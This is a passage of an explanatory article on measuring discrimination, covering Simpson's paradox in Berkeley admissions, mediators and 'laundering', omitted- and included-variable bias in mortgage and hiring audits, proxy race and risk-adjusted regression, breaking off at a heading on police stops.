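# When adding information to a model reduces unfairness and when it launders it

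## What it means to add information, and why it can change the verdict

Discrimination is hard to measure because people differ in many ways at once. When an employer hires fewer women than men, or a bank refuses more Black applicants than white ones, a difference in experience or income may seem to explain the gap. Statisticians and courts have to decide which of these differences to take into account when they judge past decisions, as do the people who build software that scores applicants, borrowers or defendants. Their choice can turn a finding of discrimination into a finding of none, or the reverse. The standard illustration comes from the University of California, Berkeley.

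### Graduate admissions at Berkeley, 1973

In the fall of 1973, Berkeley's Graduate Division considered 12,763 applicants to 101 departments. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women, a difference that chance would almost never produce in a pool of that size. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), the statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell looked for the departments responsible and found few. Of the 85 departments they analysed, four favoured men and six favoured women by a statistically significant margin.

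Two of the six largest departments, which the published data identify only by letter, are enough to show how both findings can be true.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Both together | 1,198 | 45% | 449 | 25% |

Women did better than men in A and slightly better in F, yet far worse in the total. Department A took most of the people who applied and F took hardly anyone, and 69% of these men had applied to A, against 24% of the women. An overall admission rate is a weighted average of the departmental rates, and the weights are the shares of applicants who chose each department:

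- Men: 0.69 × 62% + 0.31 × 6% ≈ 45%
- Women: 0.24 × 82% + 0.76 × 7% ≈ 25%

The reversal disappears when departments' admission rates are averaged using the same weights for men and women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) did this for the six largest departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The weighted admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women, compared with about 45% and 30% when the departments are simply pooled.

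This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into parts makes an association appear, vanish or reverse. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described the effect around 1900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a reversal requires the dividing factor to be related to both the group and the outcome. Here, department was related to both gender and admission, because women applied more often to the departments that were hard to get into.

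In this example, sex is the *protected attribute*, a trait for which law or morality forbids or restricts unequal treatment. Department is a *covariate*, any other recorded fact about a person that an analysis or model uses. The gap of nearly ten points between all the men and all the women is the *raw disparity*. The gap between men and women who applied to the same department is a *conditional disparity*, and each possible set of covariates has its own conditional disparity.

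### What the table leaves open

Was the choice of department a good reason for the gap, or part of the problem? No amount of staring at the table will settle that. The usual way to see why is to draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from X to Y means that a change in X would bring about a change in Y. The simplest diagram for Berkeley has two routes:

- Sex → Admission
- Sex → Department → Admission

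Department is a *mediator* here, meaning that sex affects it and it affects the outcome. Comparing men and women within each department closes the route through department and leaves the direct one. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) quotes a thought experiment about the direct route by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these diagrams. The women keep their department preferences and change only the sex on the application form. If that would not change anyone's chances, the committees are not discriminating by sex.

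The core issue in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), which deals with fairness audits in law, is whether discrimination that passes through a mediator is justifiable. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), conditional comparisons are appropriate if one assumes the mediators are legitimate, which, like justifiability, is not a statistical condition.

Nor can we tell from the data whether the dividing factor is a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two medical cases. In one, a patient's sex influences both who takes a drug and who recovers, so a researcher should compare men with men and women with women. In the other, a contraceptive pill raises the risk of blood clots by changing the blood's chemistry and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which causes clots. A researcher who wants the pill's net effect should not divide the women by pregnancy. Yet the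 two cases can produce identical tables. Department is a mediator, like pregnancy, and the only justification for dividing by it is that someone investigating discrimination often wants to know the effect through one route, not the net effect.

Bickel's team saw a problem in the other route, women's choice of department. They wrote that women "are shunted by their socialization and education" toward fields that were more crowded and less well funded. For that reason, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) holds that one can still judge the outcome unfair even if the committees were unbiased. The university itself may also contribute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls it "a strong normative statement" to count only direct effects as discriminatory, because some departments may have been hostile to women, who then applied elsewhere. A university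 could also give too little money and too few places to the departments that women preferred. In either case, the committees' figures would look just as even-handed.

The argument that clears the departments of bias also has a technical gap. In the 1970s, the statistician William Kruskal objected that something unrecorded, such as state of residence, might influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose out-of-state applicants favor certain departments and also face a higher bar. Then the men and women within a department may differ in residence even if the men and women in the whole pool do not, and comparing them mixes the effect of sex with the effect of residence. Preparation could work the same way. Women who applied to engineering in 1973, when few women did, may have been better qualified than the men who applied, in which case equal admission rates would be a sign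 of bias. Bickel's team had pictured the applicants as fish of identical size swimming toward a net, the females toward the small mesh and the males toward the large. The identical size stood for equal qualifications, which was an assumption, since the data contain no measure of anyone's qualifications.

Bhadane and colleagues worked out what one can still conclude if hidden causes of this kind may exist. An explanation with no direct effect of sex remains possible as long as, for every department *d*,

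max P(*d* and admitted | sex) + max P(*d* and rejected | sex) ≤ 1,

where each maximum picks whichever sex has the higher probability. They tested the six largest departments by drawing a million samples from the range of probabilities that the data support, and found no violation. Their conclusion is that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these data.

That verdict reflects how permissive the assumption is more than anything the committees did. The left-hand side cannot exceed the share of all men who applied to *d* plus the share of all women who did, and that sum is below 45% in all six departments. The inequality would therefore have held even if every committee had admitted all its men and rejected all its women. To get an answer, an auditor has to use outside knowledge of how applicants and committees behaved to rule out some hidden causes.

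Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the diagram itself. Drawing an arrow from sex to department assumes that sex and the pattern of who studies what are separate, so that one could change either without changing the other. They compare this with trying to measure the effect of being Catholic while controlling for belief in the resurrection of Christ, when that belief is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it. Likewise, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so an analyst who holds it constant removes part of what is being studied. Even if they are right, the departmental figures can still be useful as evidence of how committees treated the applicants in front of them, though they do not measure the effect of sex apart from its social meaning.

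### Auditing decisions and making them

Bickel and his colleagues were judging decisions that other people had already made. The general form of that exercise is an *audit regression*, a statistical analysis of past decisions that asks whether group membership still predicts the outcome among people with the same covariates. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, were already recommending such adjustments to anyone checking a selection process for discrimination. (Where they detected an advantage for one sex, it went to the sex with fewer applicants to the program.)

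A *decision model* takes facts about a person and produces an output that somebody uses to make a decision about that person, as a bank uses a credit score. Adding a covariate to a decision model can change who is accepted, whereas adding one to an audit changes only the account of decisions already made.

*Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (Rothstein, 2022) studies another example from Berkeley, a pilot in which the university invited some undergraduate applicants to submit letters of recommendation. Readers evaluated the same applications with and without the letters, so Rothstein could see how the letters changed the scores.

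An argument that is sound for an audit may fail for a decision model. In the audit, department explained the gap in admissions and cleared the committees of treating men and women differently. But suppose the Graduate Division built a model to predict which applicants would finish their degrees, and included the department each person applied to. Bickel's team noted that the fields women entered were generally "less productive of completed degrees". The model would therefore give lower scores to applicants to those fields, most of all where women were numerous, and using it would create a gap in admissions between men and women.

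Information can also improve a decision but hide bias when an auditor adjusts for it. A letter may well help a reader judge an applicant, which is a reason to use it in the decision. Rothstein also built an index of letter strength that measures a letter's predicted effect on the applicant's score. The index is a sensible tool for studying letters, but an auditor who compared only applicants with equal index values would be adjusting for the readers' own reactions and would miss any bias in them.

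A careful audit reports the raw and the conditional disparity together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) pairs a test for each, which allows four results: both tests find a gap, neither does, only the raw test does, or only the conditional test does. Berkeley is an example of the third, since a raw gap there disappeared after conditioning. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports an example of the fourth from the training of language models. Efforts to make the models fairer on a targeted attribute seemed in the aggregate to do no harm on others, but a breakdown by context revealed significantly worse results in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

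US law makes a related distinction between *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that this is broader than Pearl's direct effect, because Title VII, the federal employment statute, requires only that the attribute be "a motivating factor" among others. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a group without sufficient justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likens it to comparing the rates at which a model selects each group. That comparison measures a raw disparity, but in law the justification matters as much as the rates.

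In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an electricity company required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and Black people were less likely than white people to have one. The diagram is the same as in the Berkeley case, with race in place of sex and the diploma in place of department. An audit that compared only people with the same schooling might have found nothing wrong. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company because no business necessity justified the requirement.

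### Laundering

If Duke Power had said that the racial gap in its better jobs was due to diplomas, that could have been true without justifying the gap. *Laundering* is making an unjustified disparity look justified by attributing it to a covariate.

Laundering differs from lying because nobody has to state a falsehood. The records can be accurate and the regression correct, and the analyst may sincerely believe the conclusion. It also differs from ordinary error, because better data tends to improve a miscount or an estimate from too few cases but only makes a laundered result more precise. The mistake is to infer that a covariate excuses the gap because it accounts for the gap, and no calculation checks that inference.

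By this definition, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell did not launder unfairness, because they cleared the admissions committees but blamed earlier schooling and socialization. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* observes that retellings often end with the reversal, which leaves them more open to the charge of laundering. The shortened version also appears in tests for language models. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a question about two departments whose admission rates reverse in this way, and the expected answer is that one should compare applicants "within relevant strata". It is right to reject a verdict based on the totals alone, but whether the new verdict is sound depends on which strata count as relevant.

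### The case for adding information and the case against it

Some hold that more legitimate information reduces unfairness. Fairness requires treating like cases alike, and nobody can tell which cases are alike without knowing something about them. Overall figures can make fair committees look biased, as they did at Berkeley, and they can also hide real bias. If one department favours men and another favours women by as much, the biases may cancel in the overall figures, even though the first discriminated against women and the second against men. Knowing little about applicants does not make decision-makers neutral either, because they have to guess, and the easiest guess is the group average. Each relevant fact about an individual reduces their need to rely on that average.

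Their opponents hold that more information entrenches unfairness. Where a society has treated two groups differently for generations, almost every fact that predicts success partly reflects that treatment. An analyst who adds such facts to an audit one after another can explain a little more of the gap each time, until none of it is left unexplained. A decision model given the same facts reproduces the old pattern more accurately and supplies a respectable reason for each refusal. The institution being examined has usually collected the facts itself and has a strong incentive to call them legitimate. The opponents therefore argue that anyone who assumes the added information is legitimate is assuming what is in dispute.

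Both sides can accept every number in the Berkeley table and still disagree about who has to justify what. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two starting points close to theirs. A skeptic suspects every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it runs through a *resolving variable*, one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A benevolent observer allows every path unless it runs through a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for the attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even if both sides agreed on the resolving variables, no test that uses only the recorded data could determine in general whether a predictor discriminates in the skeptic's sense.

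## Missing facts that look like discrimination

An auditor rarely sees everything the decision-maker saw. Suppose a loan officer refuses applicants because of unpaid debts, but the auditor's file has no record of anyone's debts. If the officer refuses people in one group more often for this reason, the auditor will find a gap that looks like discrimination, even if the officer never considered anyone's group. Statisticians call this error *omitted-variable bias*, and a few lines of algebra show how large it is.

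### The formula

Let *Y* stand for the outcome (1 for an approval, 0 for a refusal), let *G* be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let *X* be a covariate such as a credit score. Suppose the lender's decisions follow

*Y* = *a* + *bG* + *cX* + error,

where the error averages zero in each group. The auditor wants to know *b*, the difference in treatment between an A and a B who have the same *X*. The number *c* is the weight that the lender gives to *X*. Averaging the equation over each group gives

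- Group A: average *Y* = *a* + *b* + *c* × (average *X* in A)
- Group B: average *Y* = *a* + *c* × (average *X* in B)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a raw disparity of *b* + *cd*, where *d* is the average *X* in A minus the average *X* in B. An auditor without a record of *X* can compute only this sum and will be wrong by *cd* if they report it as *b*.

The bias is zero if the lender ignores *X* or if the groups have the same average *X*. Otherwise its size depends on both how heavily the lender weighs *X* and how much the group averages differ, so leaving out a factor that matters a lot to lenders biases the audit only slightly if the groups barely differ in it.

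Take a lender who approves 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers, whatever their group.

| | High scorers approved | Low scorers approved | Share who score high | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 78% |
| Group B | 90% | 50% | 40% | 66% |

The overall approval rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% for group A and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% for group B. A high score raises the chance of approval by 0.4, and the share of high scorers is 0.3 higher in group A, so *cd* = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. This equals the entire 12-point gap, so *b* is zero.

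Leaving out the scores can also hide discrimination. Suppose the same lender starts to discriminate against group A and approves only 78% of its high scorers and 38% of its low scorers. Group A's overall approval rate falls to 66%, the same as group B's. An auditor without the scores would see no gap and clear the lender, even though every member of group A has a 12-point lower chance of approval because of the discrimination.

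Real audits usually hold some covariates fixed. The formula still works, but *d* becomes the remaining difference in *X* between members of the two groups with the same values of those covariates. If income predicts credit scores well, an audit that controls for income already accounts for part of the missing score.

### Boston, 1990

The best-known attempt to fill in the missing facts began with the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a US law that makes lenders report who applied for a mortgage and the outcome of each application. The 1990 figures showed that lenders were refusing Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. Lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories, debts and other things they consider, so in the terms above they were attributing the whole gap to *cd*.

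In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) tested that reply by collecting the facts lenders said were missing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, where they worked, asked 131 local lenders for 38 more pieces of information about every Black and Hispanic applicant from 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. After the team discarded incomplete and unsuitable files, 3,062 applications remained. Lenders had refused 28% of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of the white ones.

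The lenders were partly right. Even among successful applicants, 23% of Black and Hispanic borrowers had a poor credit history, compared with 15% of white borrowers. Black and Hispanic borrowers also typically borrowed 85% of the home's value, compared with 77% for white borrowers. Income, the only financial fact in the original data, helped much less. Black and Hispanic applicants earned considerably less, but rejected and approved white applicants had nearly the same median income, probably because people with lower incomes tend to buy cheaper homes. So *d* was large for income and *c* was close to zero.

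Adding the new facts to the regression reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to just over 8, according to the Boston Fed's (2020) summary of the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996. In that version, 28% of minority applicants were refused, and white applicants with the same characteristics would have had a refusal rate of 20%. The gap is smaller in the 1992 version, at 17% for minority applicants against 11% for white applicants, because it compares them using the characteristics of the white applicants, who were safer borrowers. In both versions, the odds of refusal are about 1.6 or 1.7 times as high for a minority applicant as for a white applicant with the same characteristics.

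The gap did not affect all minority applicants equally. Lenders approved 97% of those with spotless files, but more than 80% of all applicants had some blemish, and lenders had wide discretion to overlook it for a compensating strength, such as a large down payment. Munnell and colleagues concluded that white applicants enjoyed "a general presumption of creditworthiness" that others did not. This kind of discrimination is hard to detect by reviewing files one at a time. Rejected minority applicants had, on average, worse files than rejected white applicants, so an examiner would find a plausible reason for almost every refusal.

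Critics said that the study still omitted variables, used a poorly specified model and contained errors in its data. Browne, in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, answered that race still affected the outcome after the researchers incorporated the concerns of some of their strongest critics. That is a good reply to any particular objection, but it cannot rule out a factor that nobody has named, because the remaining gap is always *b* plus the *cd* of whatever is still missing.

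### Nine million applications

Since 2018, US lenders have also had to report credit scores, the ratio of debt payments to income and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used the confidential version of these data for 2018 and 2019. Its main sample had nearly nine million applications. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

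Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. On average, Black applicants had lower credit scores than white applicants (685 versus 726) and wanted to borrow a larger share of the home's value (91% versus 83%).

The data also include a recommendation from underwriting software. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, the government-linked bodies that buy or insure most US mortgages, each provide a program that scores applications for risk. The programs are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as the neighbourhood. Even so, 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants did not get a positive recommendation, so lenders who always followed the software's recommendations would have produced a gap of about 9 points as well.

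Lenders don't have to follow the software's recommendation, and many impose stricter standards. Comparing applicants with the same recommendation cut the Black-white gap from 9.1 points to 4.3. Also controlling for credit score, the two ratios, income, loan size, location and lender reduced it to 2.0. With the same controls, the remaining gaps were about 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants.

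A separate set of regressions shows what each group of facts contributes. It also covers applications that never went through the software. The table gives the percentage-point difference from white applicants' denial rates.

| Facts held fixed | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
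| Also loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Also the lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The Black-white column shows the familiar pattern, in which each added fact explains a bit more of the gap. How much each fact explains depends on the order in which they are added, since people with low scores also tend to make small down payments. In the Asian column, the gap widens at first. Asian applicants had higher incomes than white applicants on average, and holding income and the other basic facts fixed nearly tripled the raw gap of 1.2 points.

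The last row, like the comparison within departments at Berkeley, removes any part of the gap that comes from who applies where.

### Looking for what is still missing

The last 2 points may be discrimination, or they may reflect facts that lenders saw but Bhutta and colleagues could not, such as an applicant's cash reserves or how long the applicant had held a job.

They used the software to test whether such unseen facts differ by race. Among applicants who looked identical in the data, the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white ones. The software could not take race into account, so the gap must have come from something else in their applications. *d* is therefore not zero, at least for Black applicants.

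To find out whether those facts also affected lenders' decisions, the authors compared strict lenders with lenient ones. They measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it denied white applicants, given everything in the data. Using only white applicants keeps any mistreatment of minorities out of the measure. They then estimated each lender's own residual gap, letting every lender weigh credit scores and the two ratios in its own way. For lender *i*, the formula becomes

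residual gap = *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ*d*.

Suppose one lender requires large cash reserves and another gives them little weight. If Black applicants have smaller reserves, the first lender will have a larger residual even if it applies the same rule to everyone. The second lender's *c* is near zero, so its residual mostly measures *b*.

Stricter lenders tended to have larger residuals, which fits this explanation. The Black-white residual was 0.7 points among the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third. Across the 100 lenders, the correlation between strictness and the residual was 0.65 for the Asian-white gap, 0.63 for the Black-white gap and 0.5 for the Hispanic-white gap.

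The paper found no sign that strict lenders only seem strict because they attract riskier customers. Black applicants to strict lenders had slightly better credit scores, if anything, and the software's unexplained racial gap was about the same at strict and lenient lenders. Lenders that were strict with white applicants were also strict with Black ones. Among government-backed loans that looked equally risky in the data, those from stricter lenders fell seriously behind on payments less often, which suggests that the extra standards were picking up real risk. The paper concludes that unseen facts explain at least part of the 1-to-2-point residual, which therefore overstates unequal treatment.

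This test is clever, but it works less well if *b* rises with strictness, which may happen. A stricter lender finds fault with more files, and the Boston study suggests that bias arises in decisions about faulty files. Lenders in the newer data were also more likely to reject minority applicants whom the software had recommended, and more likely to accept white applicants whom it had not.

The results for Hispanic and Asian applicants are also harder to explain. The software showed almost no unseen difference for them, yet their residuals rise with strictness just as steeply. If unseen facts are responsible, the software must ignore them. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that these problems could reflect poorer service to minority applicants. In a survey of people who did get mortgages,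 Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays.

Other checks gave little evidence that prejudice drives the residual. The residual was no smaller at online lenders, where applicants rarely meet anyone, and no larger where a few lenders dominate the market. It was somewhat larger in areas with more racially charged internet searches, but the software's unexplained gap was also somewhat larger there.

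### The same market without credit scores

Other researchers have found much larger gaps in the same market. Bhutta and colleagues report that *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated denial gaps of 7 to 10 points without holding individual credit scores fixed. They also cite a 2023 paper by Marco Giacoletti, Rawley Heimer and Edison Yu, which found a 7-point gap without holding credit scores or either of the two ratios fixed.

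Two studies of post-2018 data allow a cleaner comparison. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, analysed more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. The public files include debt and loan-to-value ratios but not credit scores, and Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than comparable white applicants at the same lender. Ky and Lim (2022), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, used the confidential files for 2018 to 2020, which include credit scores, and found a gap of 2.9 points. The missing scores probably explain much of the difference between the two results, though perhaps not all of it, because the studies cover somewhat different years and types of loan. García and Garriga say their unexplained gap likely reflects facts such as credit scores and liquid wealth, along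 with possible unequal treatment.

Giacoletti's team attributes at least half of the 7-point gap to unequal treatment, based on differences between racial groups in when during the month their loans closed. That is at least 3.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total residual of 2 unless the samples differ in some important way.

Bartlett and colleagues also have an answer to the problem of missing variables, though it applies to interest rates rather than denials. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee lenders against default in return for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Two borrowers who match on both therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, whatever else is in their files. The guarantee effectively sets *c* to zero for every unseen risk factor, so nobody has to collect data on those factors. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More,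 Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a summary of the working paper, gives the interest-rate gap for home-purchase loans as 7.9 basis points, or about 0.08 of a percentage point. The published version estimates the cost to Black and Latino borrowers at over $450 million a year.

The guarantee removes risk from the comparison, but prices can still differ for other reasons. Borrowers can pay more up front for a lower rate, so comparing rates alone may leave out part of the price. Bhutta and colleagues looked at both interest and fees for 2018 and 2019 and found small gaps after adjustment. Black borrowers paid 1 basis point more in interest and Hispanic borrowers paid 2 more, and both groups paid slightly higher fees. The guarantee also doesn't help much with denials, because an applicant's credit history helps determine whether the loan qualifies for it.

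### What a small residual supports

The newer evidence supports the claim that in 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders seldom denied a formal application because of the applicant's race. Bhutta and colleagues count both prejudice and *statistical discrimination*, which means using group averages to fill in facts about a person that the lender cannot see. US law forbids both in mortgage lending. An auditor cannot explain away statistical discrimination by finding the hidden fact later. The lender never saw that fact and so gave it no weight, which means the gap correctly stays in *b*.

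The authors attribute the difference between Boston's 8 points and their 2 to better compliance with fair-lending law, since both studies had detailed information about applicants. That seems plausible, though the Boston study covers only one city's home purchases in 1990, while theirs covers the whole country and includes refinancing. They also warn that discrimination could become more common again if enforcement weakens.

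The paper's method starts with the formal application, so it would miss any discouragement by lenders before that point. The paper also compared the number of applications with the number of credit checks lenders ran on people shopping for a mortgage, and found no consistent pattern against minorities. But that comparison covers only people who already had a mortgage, so it leaves out first-time buyers.

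The claim also leaves open whether the credit-score gap is just. Bhutta and colleagues state that differences in credit risk may stem partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, and they set aside errors and noise in credit files. Someone who was denied a job because of race and then fell behind on a credit card enters their regression as a person with a low score. The regression can show that the lender treated this applicant like anyone else with that score, which is useful, but not that the applicant deserved the score.

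The paper also doesn't try to determine whether lenders' standards are justified. It suggests that some of the stricter ones may not be, because the government bears most of the risk of default. A lender could apply such a standard identically to every applicant and have a residual of zero.

### When the auditor has to guess race

Mortgage auditors know each applicant's race because the law requires lenders to record it. For most other kinds of credit, US law generally forbids lenders to ask. Regulators and companies therefore often guess race from a person's surname and address, and sometimes the first name. The usual method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live. US regulators relied on such guesses in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013.

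Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how guessing people's race affects a fairness audit. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when registering, with average car-insurance prices for their postal area, age and sex. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black, as had 11% of those it labelled white.

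Mixing the groups like this shrinks the gap. If Black and white voters were the only groups, the gap between the labels would be 0.74 − 0.11 = 0.63 times the real one. Including all the groups gives a similar result. Mixing alone would reduce the Black-white price gap from $2.66 a month to $1.71.

Yet when Xin and colleagues ran the audit with guessed race, the gap came out at $3.42, larger than the true one. The guessing method relies on addresses, so it tends to label people by who their neighbours are, and insurance prices also vary by neighbourhood. A Black voter in a mostly white, cheaper area is more likely to be put in the white group, and a white voter in a mostly Black, more expensive area in the Black group. With age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment held fixed, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

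The study's design probably exaggerates the effect, because it gives everyone of the same age and sex in a postal area the same price. But mortgage studies that Xin and colleagues review have also found errors in both directions, so an auditor who knows only that the guesses are usually right cannot tell whether the estimated gap is too large or too small.

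## Controls that hide an unjustified rule

An auditor who has seen how much a missing credit score can distort the results may decide to hold fixed everything in the file. Statisticians call this a "kitchen sink" regression, and it can cause the opposite problem. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem *included-variable bias*, which is the error in an estimated disparity when the analysis holds fixed a factor that does not justify the decision.

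Ayres illustrated this problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case about an electricity company's diploma requirement. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2005 passage in which he says that controlling for diplomas in a regression of the company's hiring decisions would probably shrink the racial gap, but that the smaller gap would be no defence. Comparing only people with the same schooling removes the effect of the diploma requirement, which is the effect the audit is meant to detect.

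### The same numbers with a different verdict

An employer could have the same numbers as the lender in the previous section, with "diploma" in place of "high score" and "hired" in place of "approved". The employer hires 78% of group A and 66% of group B, and the 12-point gap again disappears among people with the same schooling. But if people without diplomas do the job just as well, the employer has no good reason for any of the gap, unlike the lender, who had a good reason for all of it.

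In the earlier formula, the raw disparity was *b* + *cd*. Here *b* is zero, *c* is the 0.4 advantage that a diploma gives, and *d* is the 0.3 difference in how common diplomas are. The auditor needed to remove *cd* as an error in the lender's case, but in the employer's case the same term, here 0.12, is the harm the auditor is trying to measure.

The hiring records don't distinguish the two cases. The usual statistical checks don't help, and may mislead. Adding the diploma makes the regression fit the employer's decisions much better because the employer used it, but a good fit only shows what the employer cared about. To find out whether diplomas matter for the work, the auditor needs data on how well people perform once hired. Even then, somebody has to decide whether performance in this job is what counts. An employer might say it wants people it can promote later, and a court would have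 to decide whether that is an acceptable reason.

Leaving out controls altogether is no solution, since some of them are legitimate. In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, the latest version of their paper, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a small model of *Griggs* with one control of each kind. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion equals the share of the workforce with less experience than they have. Experience is distributed in the same way among Black and white employees, but diplomas are not. Suppose that 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have one. The average chance of promotion is then

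- White employees: 0.7 × 50% = 35%
- Black employees: 0.3 × 50% = 15%

An auditor who controls only for experience finds the full 20-point gap. The gap disappears when the auditor also controls for diplomas, and that regression describes the company's rule perfectly. If experience differed by race, leaving it out would reintroduce omitted-variable bias.

The second auditor is right that the company treats Black and white employees with the same diploma and experience alike, so there is no sign of disparate treatment, which kitchen-sink regressions usually test for. The auditor's mistake is to conclude that the rule is justified.

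A kitchen-sink regression can fail even as a test of intent when the decision-maker chose the rule for its discriminatory effect. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages and federal loan insurance in minority neighbourhoods. An audit that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because neighbourhood was the means of discriminating.

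Ayres and Jonathan Borowski found the same problem when they re-examined a Los Angeles Police Department study of traffic stops, according to the Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*. Some of the study's control variables had no plausible justification, and they made the impact on minorities look significantly smaller than it was.

### Capping what a factor can explain

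Most real factors fall between the credit score and the useless diploma. A postcode may partly indicate an applicant's finances and also stand in for race. Jung and colleagues note that even in *Griggs*, a diploma probably predicted job performance at least slightly.

Ayres's proposal was to include such factors but cap their coefficients at a level that somebody can justify. In terms of the formula, let *k* be the largest weight that the factor deserves. The unjustified part of the gap is then

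*b* + (*c* − *k*)*d*.

Suppose diploma holders do the job a little better, enough to justify a 10-point advantage in hiring but not the 40 points the employer gives them. Then *k* is 0.1, so 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 points of the gap, is justified and the other 9 points are not.

This also shows why the usual choice between including a factor and leaving it out is crude. Leaving it out sets *k* to zero, so none of its effect counts as justified. Including it without a cap sets *k* equal to *c*, so whatever weight the employer used counts as justified, however large.

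Finding *k* is difficult because an auditor with 30 covariates would have to defend 30 caps, and the company's lawyers would dispute each one. Jung and colleagues look for a way to set all the caps together using data on outcomes.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, applies to decisions with a clear, measurable aim. A bank wants borrowers who will repay, and an officer who frisks someone wants to find a weapon. The method has three steps.

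To estimate each person's risk, the auditor trains a model to predict the outcome from everything known before the decision, including race and possible proxies for it. Outcomes are usually available for only some people. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and the police learn whether a frisk would turn up a weapon only if they frisk. In the police example, the auditor therefore trains the model on the people who were frisked and uses it to estimate the risk for everyone else.

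**Compare people at equal risk.** The auditor then runs a second regression, this time of the decision, with the estimated risk as the only control. In its simplest form,

chance of being frisked = *a* + *g* + *r* × risk,

where *g* is zero for the comparison group and, for any other group, the extra chance of being frisked at the same risk.

This step gives the right answer in both examples above. Credit scores predict repayment, so the lender's applicants with equal risk have equal scores, and the gap disappears. The employer's diploma requirement predicts nothing, so having a diploma doesn't change an applicant's estimated performance. The comparison still includes people with and without one, and the 12-point gap remains.

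**Test for unseen factors.** The auditor asks how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the conclusion.

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler test that uses only the outcomes of decisions. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. But Jung and colleagues show that this test can suggest a double standard where there is none. Suppose that white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A bank that lends to everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, yet its Black borrowers repay more often because they are further above the cutoff. Comparing people at the same level of risk avoids this problem, which is known as *infra-marginality*.

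### 2.2 million police stops

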